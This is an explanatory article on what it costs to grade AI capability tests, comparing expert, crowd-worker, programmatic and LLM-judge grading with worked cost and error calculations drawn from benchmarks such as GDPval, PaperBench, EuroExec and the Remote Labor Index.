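# The cost of grading AI capability tests: automated graders compared with human experts

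## Who grades an AI model's answers, and what does grading involve?

A capability assessment tests what an AI model can do. It usually consists of a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or pieces of office work. The model attempts each task, a grader grades each attempt, and the model's score is the average grade. AI companies use these scores to compare models and to watch for abilities that could become dangerous. The grader can be a specialist in the field, a person without special training, a short computer program or another AI model. A human grade can cost more than a thousand times as much as an automated one, and each kind of grader makes different mistakes.

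Most of the models tested are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce prose, computer code or other files. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how grading such output has changed. Human judgement was the original standard, but it was slow, costly and inconsistent. Researchers then adopted automatic metrics, which work well when a task has a definite answer but badly when it asks for an essay or a report. LLMs that can follow grading instructions became a third option.

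### From task to score

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at the AI company OpenAI tested models on office work from 44 occupations. Each task contains a request, often with reference files, and an experienced professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For the main results, the team gave each model three runs, or attempts, at each of 220 tasks. Testers repeat runs because a model's output varies.

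Three professionals from the relevant occupation then graded each run. They compared the model's product with the human's, both unlabeled, and either picked the better one or called a tie. Each model received nine grades per task, or 1,980 in total, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

The number of grades needed grows quickly because it is the product of the numbers of tasks, runs, models and grading criteria. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a study of how well AI agents work out what unfamiliar software does, produced 630 write-ups from nine models. Each write-up had to be checked on seven points, for a total of 4,410 checks. The researchers considered it impractical to do this by hand, so they used an LLM, after comparing its grades with expert labels on 96 write-ups by humans.

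Testers of agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools, also have to decide what to grade. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

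### The graders, from cheapest to most expensive

An invented task shows what each grader can do. The model must write a two-page legal memo on whether a bakery has renewed its lease, with the arguments on each side and the court decisions that support them. The bakery may renew if it gives notice by registered post before 30 June. It sent an email on 20 June instead, and the landlord replied "thanks, noted".

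A programmatic check follows fixed rules. It may run code to see whether it works, or match an answer against a known one. For the memo, a program could confirm the page count, find the date 30 June and look up whether each cited case exists, but it could not tell whether a case supports the argument. Some programs measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of legal grading, points out that this penalises a defensible argument for using different words.

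Rigid rules can also reject correct answers to simple questions. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers. Anthropic found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some task descriptions were ambiguous. The score rose to 95% after staff fixed these and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, so fixing the grader accounts for only part of the rise.

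An LLM judge is a large language model used as an automated grader. It receives the memo with grading instructions and returns a grade, often with reasons. It could recognise, in any wording, the point that an email is not registered post, or the argument that the landlord's reply waived the requirement. It might miss that a higher court has since overruled one of the cited cases. It might also reward padding. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained lists and lengthened each by repeating its list in other words. Two of the three judges they tried preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those models are now old, but Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, still list length among the known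 biases of LLM graders. Newer judges can search for documents or run code before they grade, so one could look up the overruled case, though this takes more computing per grade.

Crowd workers are people without qualifications in the field, whom testers often recruit through online platforms. They could say whether the memo is clear and answers the question, and which of two memos they would rather receive. Few could tell whether the memo states the law correctly. Crowd workers cost more than an LLM judge but don't necessarily grade better. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, with three nonexperts on each of two tests, the best LLM grader did at least as well as the nonexperts.

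Expert grading is done by people qualified in the task's field, in this case property lawyers. A lawyer could assess everything above and also recognise a sound argument that nobody had anticipated. But studies differ in whom they count as experts. Zheng and colleagues' 58 "expert-level" graders were mostly graduate students, while GDPval drew its graders from the occupations it tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore requires developers to state their graders' qualifications. It also requires them to state whether they checked any automated grader against humans.

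Many assessments mix these graders. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, 44 of the 60 tasks have programmatic checks, but the results are only evidence for an LLM judge and never count as the score. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) graded 153 data-analysis tasks using strict text matching, then a more lenient LLM, then a human who inspected extracts.

### Rubrics and pairwise comparison

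In pointwise grading, the grader assesses one answer at a time, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. A rubric for the memo might give two points for identifying the notice requirement, three for the waiver argument, three for valid authorities and two for clear advice. A memo that meets every criterion except valid authorities scores 7 out of 10.

Rubrics for larger tasks can contain hundreds of criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and broke the work into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. Each paper's criteria form a tree. The grader marks each item at the lowest level as pass or fail, each higher branch takes the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the agent's score for that paper.

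In pairwise comparison, the grader chooses the better of two answers to the same task, and the score is a win rate. People seem to find this easier to do consistently. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising attorneys graded legal answers written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. But the experimenters had created the levels by prompting a model, so the better answers were better in every respect. Real memos differ in which issues they cover, and graders record those differences when they use a rubric.

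A win rate can also rank the memo above another without showing that either is good enough to send to a client. Comparing every model with every other takes 45 pairs per task for ten models and 190 for twenty, although comparing each model with a fixed opponent, such as the human professional in GDPval, avoids this growth. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that LLM judges chose a model's answer 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. The usual remedy is to grade each pair twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of grades.

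### Checking a cheap grader against an expensive one

Testers check a cheap grader against reference grades, which they treat as correct and which usually come from experts. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two graders give the same grade, with partial credit where grades can partly match. In GDPval, a win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement on one item is 1 minus the difference between the two grades. If an expert records a win and the automated grader records a tie, their agreement on that item is 0.5.

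A useless grader can still have a high agreement rate with experts. If 80% of memos deserve a pass, a program that passes every memo agrees with the experts 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected from chance and 1 for perfect agreement. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a grader with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, has a kappa of about 0.48.

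The agreement rate also does not show whether a grader tends to score too high or too low. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, so their effect on the final score shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Grading more items does not reduce grader bias, which is the average difference between a grader's scores and the reference grades. If a judge scores memos six points too high on average, the average score across ten thousand memos will still be about six points too high.

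The bias often differs between models, and it can then change their rankings. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good memos and 20% of bad ones. A model whose memos are good 80% of the time will get a pass rate of 76% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a model whose memos are good 20% of the time will get 34%. The measured gap is 42 points instead of the true 60, even though the judge applied the same standard to both models. Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's two pass rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate them from answers that humans have labelled.

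*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is less dependable if the judge's error rates change from model to model. One possible cause is self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favour answers from itself or related models. Anand measured how much judges differ in which models they score highly. On MT-Bench with pointwise grading, they differed so much that no number of extra questions could bring a single judge's scores up to the conventional standard of reliability. Enough extra questions could do so on three other question sets when he used only current judges, and the problem almost disappeared under pairwise comparison.

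Experts also disagree with each other, which complicates any claim that a machine is "as good as" an expert. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 graders read each script. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of .58, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, while the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of .96.

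These two figures show how much the result depends on the choice of reference. Suppose each professor's grade is a shared opinion plus that professor's own independent error. A judge that always gave the shared opinion would correlate at about .76 with a single professor (the square root of .58) and at about .98 with the average of the 17. It would also agree more closely with any one professor than a second professor would. A fair test compares the machine and a human expert with the same reference, but studies often score the machine against a panel's average or majority and the humans against each other.

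An automated grader's rate of agreement with experts therefore means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

### What an assessment costs

Grading is one of four costs in a capability assessment. Testers pay fixed costs once and marginal costs for each additional run or grade. PaperBench illustrates all four costs at early 2025 prices.

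| Cost | When testers pay it | Example from PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Making the tasks | Once per task | Choosing 20 papers and writing clarifications with their authors |
| Running the model | For every run | About $400 per attempt at a paper |
| Setting up the grader | Once, and again if the grader changes | Several weeks per paper to write a rubric; hand-graded attempts at five papers to check the LLM judge |
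| Producing each grade | For every graded run | About $66 with the LLM judge, or tens of hours of an expert's time |

A cheaper grader lowers only the last of these costs and may raise the third, because someone has to build and check it. Once the LLM judge was in place, one pass through the 20 papers cost about $8,000 to run and $1,320 to grade.

The price of one grade is a poor guide to value. Here, cost-effectiveness means the accuracy of the final score per dollar and per day. Suppose, with invented prices, that an expert charges $100 to grade a memo and makes no errors, while an LLM judge costs $1 per memo and inflates the pass rate by six percentage points. Assume that about half the memos deserve a pass, and ignore the cost of tasks and runs. With $3,000, the expert can grade 30 memos, and the score will typically be off by about nine points because the sample is small. The judge can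 grade 3,000, and its score will be off by about six points, nearly all of it bias. With $30,000, the expert's error falls to about three points, while the judge's stays at about six. Above about $7,000, the expert gives the more accurate score.

Anthropic advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to fewer hand-graded ones. On these numbers, that advice suits a small budget but not a large one, unless the tester can measure the automated judge's bias and subtract it. Time can also change the choice, because a few lawyers may need weeks to grade 300 memos, and a score that arrives after the company has released the model is of little use for deciding whether to release it.

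## What does expert grading cost, and what limits it?

The cost of expert grading is the number of grades times the hours per grade times the hourly rate, plus the expense of finding experts and checking their qualifications. Testers seldom publish all of these figures. OpenAI published most of them for GDPval, so outsiders can estimate its grading cost.

### The price of grading one model on GDPval

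Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that have the highest total earnings and consist mainly of computer work. The 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. In one example task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn two reference documents into a formatted procedure for handling reservations.

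The graders ranked two or more products at a time and wrote a justification for each choice. The products had no labels, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and Claude often wrote in the first person.

On average, a published task takes a professional 9.49 hours and is worth $398 at the occupation's median wage, or about $42 an hour. If each comparison takes one hour, the 1,980 comparisons for one model cost about $83,000. This estimate is low, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that each expert's first grading of a task took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. At $86 per comparison, grading one model costs about $170,000, and grading all seven (13,860 comparisons) costs about $1.2 million.

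These figures are illustrative because OpenAI has not reported what it paid its graders. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. On the other hand, a first grading includes time to read the request and files, and an expert can skip much of that reading when ranking several models' work together or returning to a familiar task.

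Grading accounts for nearly all the expense of adding a model to GDPval. The team's cost ratios imply that GPT-5 completed an average task for about 76 cents, so one $86 grade cost more than a hundred times as much as running the model on the task.

### What experts earn

Advertised rates suggest that many experts charge well above $42 an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported that platforms such as Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI companies, offer professionals $100 an hour or more. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

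Those are high offers in a market with a very wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that different platforms advertised on 4 December 2026:

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

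The rates vary partly because platforms hire in different countries and at different levels of seniority. They also cover AI training work other than grading, such as writing example answers. Two listings are closer to capability assessment. In AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, Mercor offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of AI models on mineral exploration data. In Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, it offers $50 to $60 an hour for help with benchmarking models, to postgraduate students or people with a degree and two or three years' experience.

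At $100 an hour, grading one model on GDPval would cost about $200,000 if each comparison took an hour and about $360,000 if each took 109 minutes. The hourly rate matters a great deal, but the time per grade and the number of grades vary more between assessments.

### Two other assessments graded by hand

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the kinds of business decisions that European executives face. They screened CVs and interviewed candidates individually to select 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management. The experts drew on cases they had worked on to write 413 questions, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer must do. One question asks for a board memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy.

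Two experts graded every answer independently. Each scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, then marked it against the checklist and ranked the six models' answers. This took an expert about five hours per question, or 50 minutes per answer, and more than 4,000 hours in total. A question counted as solved if the average quality score was at least 3 and the answer met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved the most questions (56.9%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and Mistral Large solved the fewest (18.4%). The experts also wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions. Other experts, who did not know which answers were human, graded these as solved 92.4% of the time, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5's answers to the same questions.

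The team graded more questions than it needed to rank the models. A typical random subset of 100 questions was enough to separate each model from the next at the 1% significance level. Grading only 100 questions would have taken about 1,000 hours instead of 4,000, but the typical error on Fable 5's solve rate would have been about five percentage points instead of about two and a half.

Grading was much faster in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers and kept 240, including 3D models, animations and floor plans, which had taken the professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. Trained workers and subject experts compared each AI product with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three graders spent an average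 of 11.4 minutes each, and a majority vote decided the result.

The graders could work so quickly because most of the AI products were plainly bad. About 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and graders had instructions to stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer, and graders to disagree more, as the models' work improves. The best score has since risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center tried an LLM judge as a replacement for human graders, but GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% with the judge and 6.25% with human graders, so the Center kept using humans.

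Using the same invented rate of $100 an hour for all three assessments shows how much their designs affect the price:

| Assessment | Grades per model | Time per grade | Expert hours per model | Cost per model at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,980 | 60 to 109 minutes | 1,980 to 3,600 | $198,000 to $360,000 |
| EuroExec | 826 | About 50 minutes | About 690 | About $69,000 |
| Remote Labor Index | Up to 720 | 11.4 minutes | Up to 137 | Up to $13,700 |

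EuroExec's true cost was probably lower. Its experts received a fixed monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in their own countries.

### What a second and third grader add

All three assessments paid for more than one grader per answer. Whether this is good value depends on why grades vary. Suppose a model attempts n tasks once each and k experts grade every attempt. The variance of its average score is

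(a + b/k) / n

Here a is the variance in the quality of the model's work across tasks, and b is the variance from experts disagreeing about the same work. Adding graders reduces only the b term, while adding tasks reduces both.

GDPval's results give rough values for a and b. If we ignore ties and assume that the model wins half the time, a single win-or-lose grade has a variance of 0.25. Two experts disagreed about 29% of the time, and b is half the disagreement rate for such grades, or 0.146, which leaves 0.104 for a. More than half of the variation in single grades therefore comes from differences between graders. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work that had lost to the human's, they preferred the model's version in about 23% of ratings, which also points to differences between graders.

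The square root of the variance is the typical error of the score. With these values it falls as follows, at $86 per grade:

| Number of grades | Cost | Typical error with all grades on the same 220 tasks | Typical error with every grade on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | $18,920 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 440 | $37,840 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 660 | $56,760 | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |

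The third grader costs as much as the second but removes about a third as much error. No number of graders could bring the error below 2.2 points, because the 220 tasks are only a sample of the work in these occupations. If more tasks are available, as they were to OpenAI, spreading the same number of grades across them gives a more accurate average.

New tasks cost money too, though. For a fixed budget, the best number of graders per task is

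k = √((b/a) × (cost of another task / cost of another grade))

If the tasks already exist and the only added cost is the 76-cent run, the formula gives a best number of graders far below one, so one grader is enough. If each new task requires $398 of a professional's time, the best number is about 2.6. If testers reuse each task for seven models, that cost falls to $57 per model and the best number falls to about one. Each GDPval task also went through an average of five reviews, and adding their cost would raise the number again.

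Better instructions, such as a checklist, can improve reliability more than adding another grader. In EuroExec, two experts' checklist results for the same answer had a correlation of 0.52, while their general quality scores had a correlation of 0.29. Averaging the scores of k graders raises a reliability of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so general quality scores reach 0.45 with two graders and 0.55 with three, compared with 0.52 for a single grader using a checklist. The two experts who graded one answer to the grocery question gave it average quality scores of 4.2 and 1.8 out of 5, but credited it with 2 and 1.5 of the 8 checklist items. Consistent grades can still be inaccurate, however, and a checklist may omit something that a good expert would notice.

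Extra graders are most useful when a model nearly always fails. Suppose that 2.5% of a model's projects are good enough, and that each grader passes all of these but also passes 3% of the bad ones. One grader would report a success rate of about 5.4%, more than double the true rate, and grading more projects would not fix this. If the graders make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three passes only about 0.3% of the bad projects and reports about 2.8%. Voting cannot catch a flaw that all three overlook. Remote Labor Index therefore also checked every pass by hand, along with 50 projects that graders had rejected, and found no wrong rejections.

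A team can also save money by using the third grader only when the first two disagree, since a third vote cannot change a pass-or-fail result that two graders agree on. Graders in the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, so grading this way would take about 2.06 grades per project instead of 3, or 31% less work.

Chance alone could produce that much agreement, since two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. When the graders compared two AI products with each other and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Those comparisons took longer, at 17.4 minutes each. A tester needs at least two graders to calculate agreement, but only a sample of the answers needs more than one grader.

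### Limits that money does not remove

A larger budget attracts more applicants, but they still have to be screened. OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, then a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to write tasks. The Remote Labor Index team revised its instructions and audited its graders until they agreed on at least 85% of a random sample. Commercial platforms can screen people faster. Applicants for Mercor's generalist role talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes, complete a paid assessment and hear back within a few days. But quick screening for research and reasoning skills cannot show whether someone is a competent tax lawyer. The supply of experts is also growing, and PYMNTS reports that they now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for paid data work.

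Grading also takes calendar time. Grading one model takes 45 comparisons in each GDPval occupation, or about 82 hours at 109 minutes per comparison. Mercor's generalist listing is for 10 to 20 hours a week. Three graders each working 15 hours a week would need about two weeks to grade one model in one occupation, and about three months to grade seven. Hiring more graders shortens the wait only if the tester has already found and vetted them. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, notes that manual grading makes it difficult to test new agents frequently.

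A model may become unavailable before testers finish evaluating it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the team had evaluated Fable 5 on 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. The model scored 16.1% on those projects, and would have scored 14.6% overall if it had failed the other 22. Grading may not have caused the delay, because each project could take up to 24 hours to run.

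Some answers are too sensitive to show to most experts. A correct answer about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or how to break into a particular network, could cause harm, and a government may classify it. The tester then needs experts who are allowed to see the material, which may require a security clearance, and paying more does not speed up a clearance. Ordinary recruitment platforms may not suit such work. Mercor's generalist role, for example, involves no confidential or proprietary information, according to its listing. Personal data can also be an obstacle, and led Mazeika and colleagues to leave out most legal work.

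The last limit is continued access to the same experts. Arnal and colleagues write that as they lose that access, adding newer models to EuroExec becomes less and less feasible unless they repeat the whole study. They also expect that a different group of graders would give different scores. Most of their experts' average quality scores fell between 3.5 and 4.0, a wider range than the 0.23-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Individual differences largely cancel in a panel of 47, but a panel recruited in another country or at another level of seniority could be stricter overall, which would make a new model look worse than it is.

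Testers can measure such a shift by asking the new graders to repeat some of the old work. For EuroExec, 200 repeated grades would take about 170 hours. Comparing every model with the same human product, as in GDPval, also helps, because a strict grader is strict about both products. OpenAI has continued expert grading this way for later models. *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that expert judges rated GPT-5.2 Thinking as good as or better than professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI has the money and the recruiting operation to assemble graders in 44 occupations again, but few other testers do.

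## What does an automated grader cost once it has been built and checked?

An LLM judge's marginal cost is the price of the computing for one more grade. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and they charge several times more for the tokens a model writes than for those it receives. One grade therefore costs

(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

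A model grader's input includes the grading instructions, the rubric, the answer, and often the task or its source documents. Its output may be a single word or several pages of reasoning. A programmatic check costs almost nothing to repeat unless it has to run slow code.

### Grading short answers

Dev and colleagues compared the cost of an LLM judge with that of human graders on two sets of short answers: a sample of 47 school students' essays and 48 answers to specialised biology questions. They sent the judge, GPT-4.1, one request per answer, with the same rubric that the human graders used.

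| Answers | LLM judge | One nonexpert at $60 an hour | One nonexpert at crowd-work rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 essays | $0.19, 10 seconds | $300, 5 hours | $79.90 |
| 48 biology answers | $0.16, 16 seconds | $240, 4 hours | $63.98 |

The judge cost about a third of a cent per biology answer, and the person cost $5. Even if the person were paid the crowd-work rate of $12 an hour plus the platform's fee, the judge would be 400 times cheaper on biology. For essays, the RAND report gives a ratio of 726, but the person cost $79.90 and the judge cost $0.19, which is a ratio of about 420. The ratio would be 726 if the judge had cost $0.11.

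The gap in time is harder to interpret because the judge can grade all the essays at once, while one person has to grade them in turn. If 47 people graded one essay each, they would finish in about six minutes, but few testers could find that many people at short notice.

None of these people were experts. Administrative assistants graded the essays, and research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the biology answers. Experts had already supplied the reference grades, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of getting those grades for someone who didn't have them. Three biologists with doctorates had graded every biology answer. If each took four hours and charged $100 an hour, the reference grades would cost $1,200. A tester who had to buy them would need to use the judge in place of a $240 nonexpert about five times to recover the money.

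The cost of running the judge also depends on how many requests testers send per answer. Dev and colleagues tried sending a separate request for each rubric item, which would take 22 requests for the longest biology rubric. Each request repeats the answer, so the cost rises with the length of the rubric. The extra requests did not make GPT-4.1 more accurate.

### Grading long work

PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, is much more expensive to grade. Starace and colleagues had the judge consider each criterion separately, giving it the paper, the criterion and the most relevant files from the agent's work each time. Papers had an average of 416 criteria, so grading one attempt used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, or roughly 120,000 input tokens per criterion. Grading one criterion cost about 16 cents, 40 times as much as grading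 a whole student essay.

The choice of model affects the cost as much as the amount of text does. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. If both used as many tokens as PaperBench's judge, grading one attempt would cost $900 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $5.80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

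To choose a judge, Starace and colleagues tested five models on the five attempts they had graded by hand. They measured accuracy with F1, which is 1 when every pass-or-fail decision matches the human's. Random guessing scored 0.49.

| Judge model | Cost per attempt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

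The team chose o3-mini because o1 cost nearly 13 times as much and scored only 0.01 higher, a difference that could easily be chance with five papers. Grading one pass through the 20 papers would have cost $16,600 with o1 instead of $1,320. The higher figure is twice the cost of running the agent.

The saving over human experts is uncertain because Starace and colleagues give two different figures for human time. They write that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, but their cost chart assumes 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. An expert then costs 18 times as much as o3-mini but only about 1.4 times as much as o1. If an expert needs 30 hours, the ratios rise to 45 and 3.6. All of these are far below the ratio of about 1,500 for short answers.

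Two shortcuts reduce the price further. In PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version of the test, the grader checks only whether the agent's code looks correct, not whether it runs or gives the right results. Grading then costs about $10 per attempt, but scores correlate only weakly with those on the full version. The other shortcut is to merge detailed criteria into broader ones. On one attempt this cut the cost by a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, but Starace and colleagues also saw cases where it worked badly.

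### Finding a cheaper judge

Newer models have made good judges much cheaper. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, tested models from several companies as judges of professional reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each judge made the same roughly 3,500 pass-or-fail decisions, and the researchers scored it on agreement with experts, minus a penalty for favouring some models' reports over others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.2 at a cost of $41.46, while gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, got the same score for $0.70.

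That tie makes the cheaper model look slightly better than it is, because Wang and colleagues chose which kinds of criteria it would reason about at length, and which briefly, after seeing results on the same reports. When it reasoned briefly about every criterion, it scored 76.7 and cost $0.50, which is still a very good price for that accuracy.

Longer reasoning often added cost without improving accuracy. GPT-5 cost $7.29 and scored 71.9 when it wrote almost nothing before its verdict. Moving from its medium to its high setting raised the cost from $11.58 to $30.34, while the score fell slightly from 76.7 to 76.0.

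Wang and colleagues claim a saving of two to three orders of magnitude, but they are comparing ProfBench with other automated assessments, not with human graders. They put the cost of evaluating the model o3 at $12 on ProfBench, $300 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, and $8,000 on PaperBench. The saving is 25-fold against HealthBench and about 670-fold against PaperBench, so only the PaperBench comparison supports the claim. They also compare their judge's cost of $0.70 with the $1,320 for grading PaperBench, but PaperBench has more than twice as many criteria and its judge receives about 70 times as much text for each.

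A more expensive judge cannot make up for missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three judges found claims that contradicted a source document, with and without access to that document. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The worst judge with the document had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, while the best judge without it scored 0.587, and guessing scores 0.5. In the bakery example, a cheap judge given the lease would probably find more errors than an expensive one without it.

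Source documents add input tokens, but the judge may need only a small part of them. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge that received the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one that received the whole source. A tester who can pick out the relevant passages can therefore pay much less and still find nearly as many errors.

### What experts do instead of grading

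An automated grader can cost little per additional answer because experts have already done much of the work. They usually write a rubric for each task, and an LLM judge applies it to every model's answers, so the experts' work becomes a fixed cost.

HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians contributed over 11 months. No physician has to read a new model's answers, so evaluating another model costs a few hundred dollars at most.

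*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese test on a similar scale. A group of 141 physicians constructed 2,500 cases, each with 30 pass-or-fail criteria, for a total of 75,000 criteria. They saved some work by reusing criteria on safety and communication across cases, and only about 42% of the criteria are unique to one case.

Writing the criteria is only part of the work of making a rubric. Of the 14 clinicians who worked on *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven wrote criteria, two defined the scope, three checked the medical evidence behind each criterion and two settled disputes. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. PaperBench's developers had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would help write rubrics for their own papers, and found it hard to train other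 people to write rubrics well enough.

Wang and colleagues report that an expert spent 10 to 20 hours on each of ProfBench's 80 tasks, writing the task and its rubric and grading three sample reports. At $100 an hour, this work would cost $80,000 to $160,000 in total, not counting the reviewers' time.

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested software that turns recordings of medical appointments into notes for the patient's file. They recorded that twenty clinicians spent 919 hours reviewing cases and writing rubrics. At $100 an hour, that comes to $91,900, or about $30 for each rubric that passed the team's check. The team used only 1,646 of these rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, so each rubric in use cost about $56.

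Before writing a rubric, the clinician looked at three to five notes on the same case and picked the best and the worst. The judge then applied the rubric to both notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. This check avoids the cost of a separate set of expert grades, but it shows only that the judge scores good notes above bad ones. The difference between two new models is usually much smaller.

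A fuller check requires many expert grades. Zheng and colleagues trained a small judge on about 58,000 decisions labelled by physicians and tested it on another 82,500. Evaluating the 11 models in their main comparison once takes 825,000 decisions, far more than the physicians labelled.

### Cheaper rubrics

Testers can also reduce the fixed cost by having experts write less. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted to keep or delete each candidate criterion and suggested changes. Criteria with at least two votes to keep them advanced. *Health-SCORE* uses general criteria, such as a rule against inventing clinical details that the user did not report. Two experts needed several weeks to check it.

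The cheapest option is to have an LLM write the rubric. Shah and colleagues paid about $0.02 per rubric, and in later experiments these rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubric on how to rank notes about as well as a second clinician's rubric did. But the task was to check whether a note recorded what the doctor and patient had said, and much of the information needed for that was in the transcript. Rubrics for harder professional work need knowledge that the LLM may lack. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria made judges about 27% more accurate. It also cites evidence that a model gives inflated scores when it applies a rubric it wrote itself.

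### When the fixed cost pays for itself

Let F be the fixed cost of setting up the automated grader, c_h the cost of one expert grade and c_a the cost of one automated grade. Experts cost c_h × N for N answers, and the automated grader costs F + c_a × N. The two totals are equal when

N = F / (c_h − c_a)

Suppose a tester spends $70,000 on rubrics and on expert grades to check the judge, and that an expert grade costs $100 and an automated grade costs $0.50. The judge breaks even after about 704 answers ($70,000 / $99.50). On a test with 100 tasks, each run once, that is about seven models.

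| Answers graded | Total cost with experts | Total cost with the automated grader | Average cost of an automated grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $70,050 | $700.50 |
| 704 | $70,400 | $70,352 | $99.93 |
| 2,000 | $200,000 | $71,000 | $35.50 |
| 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $75,000 | $7.50 |

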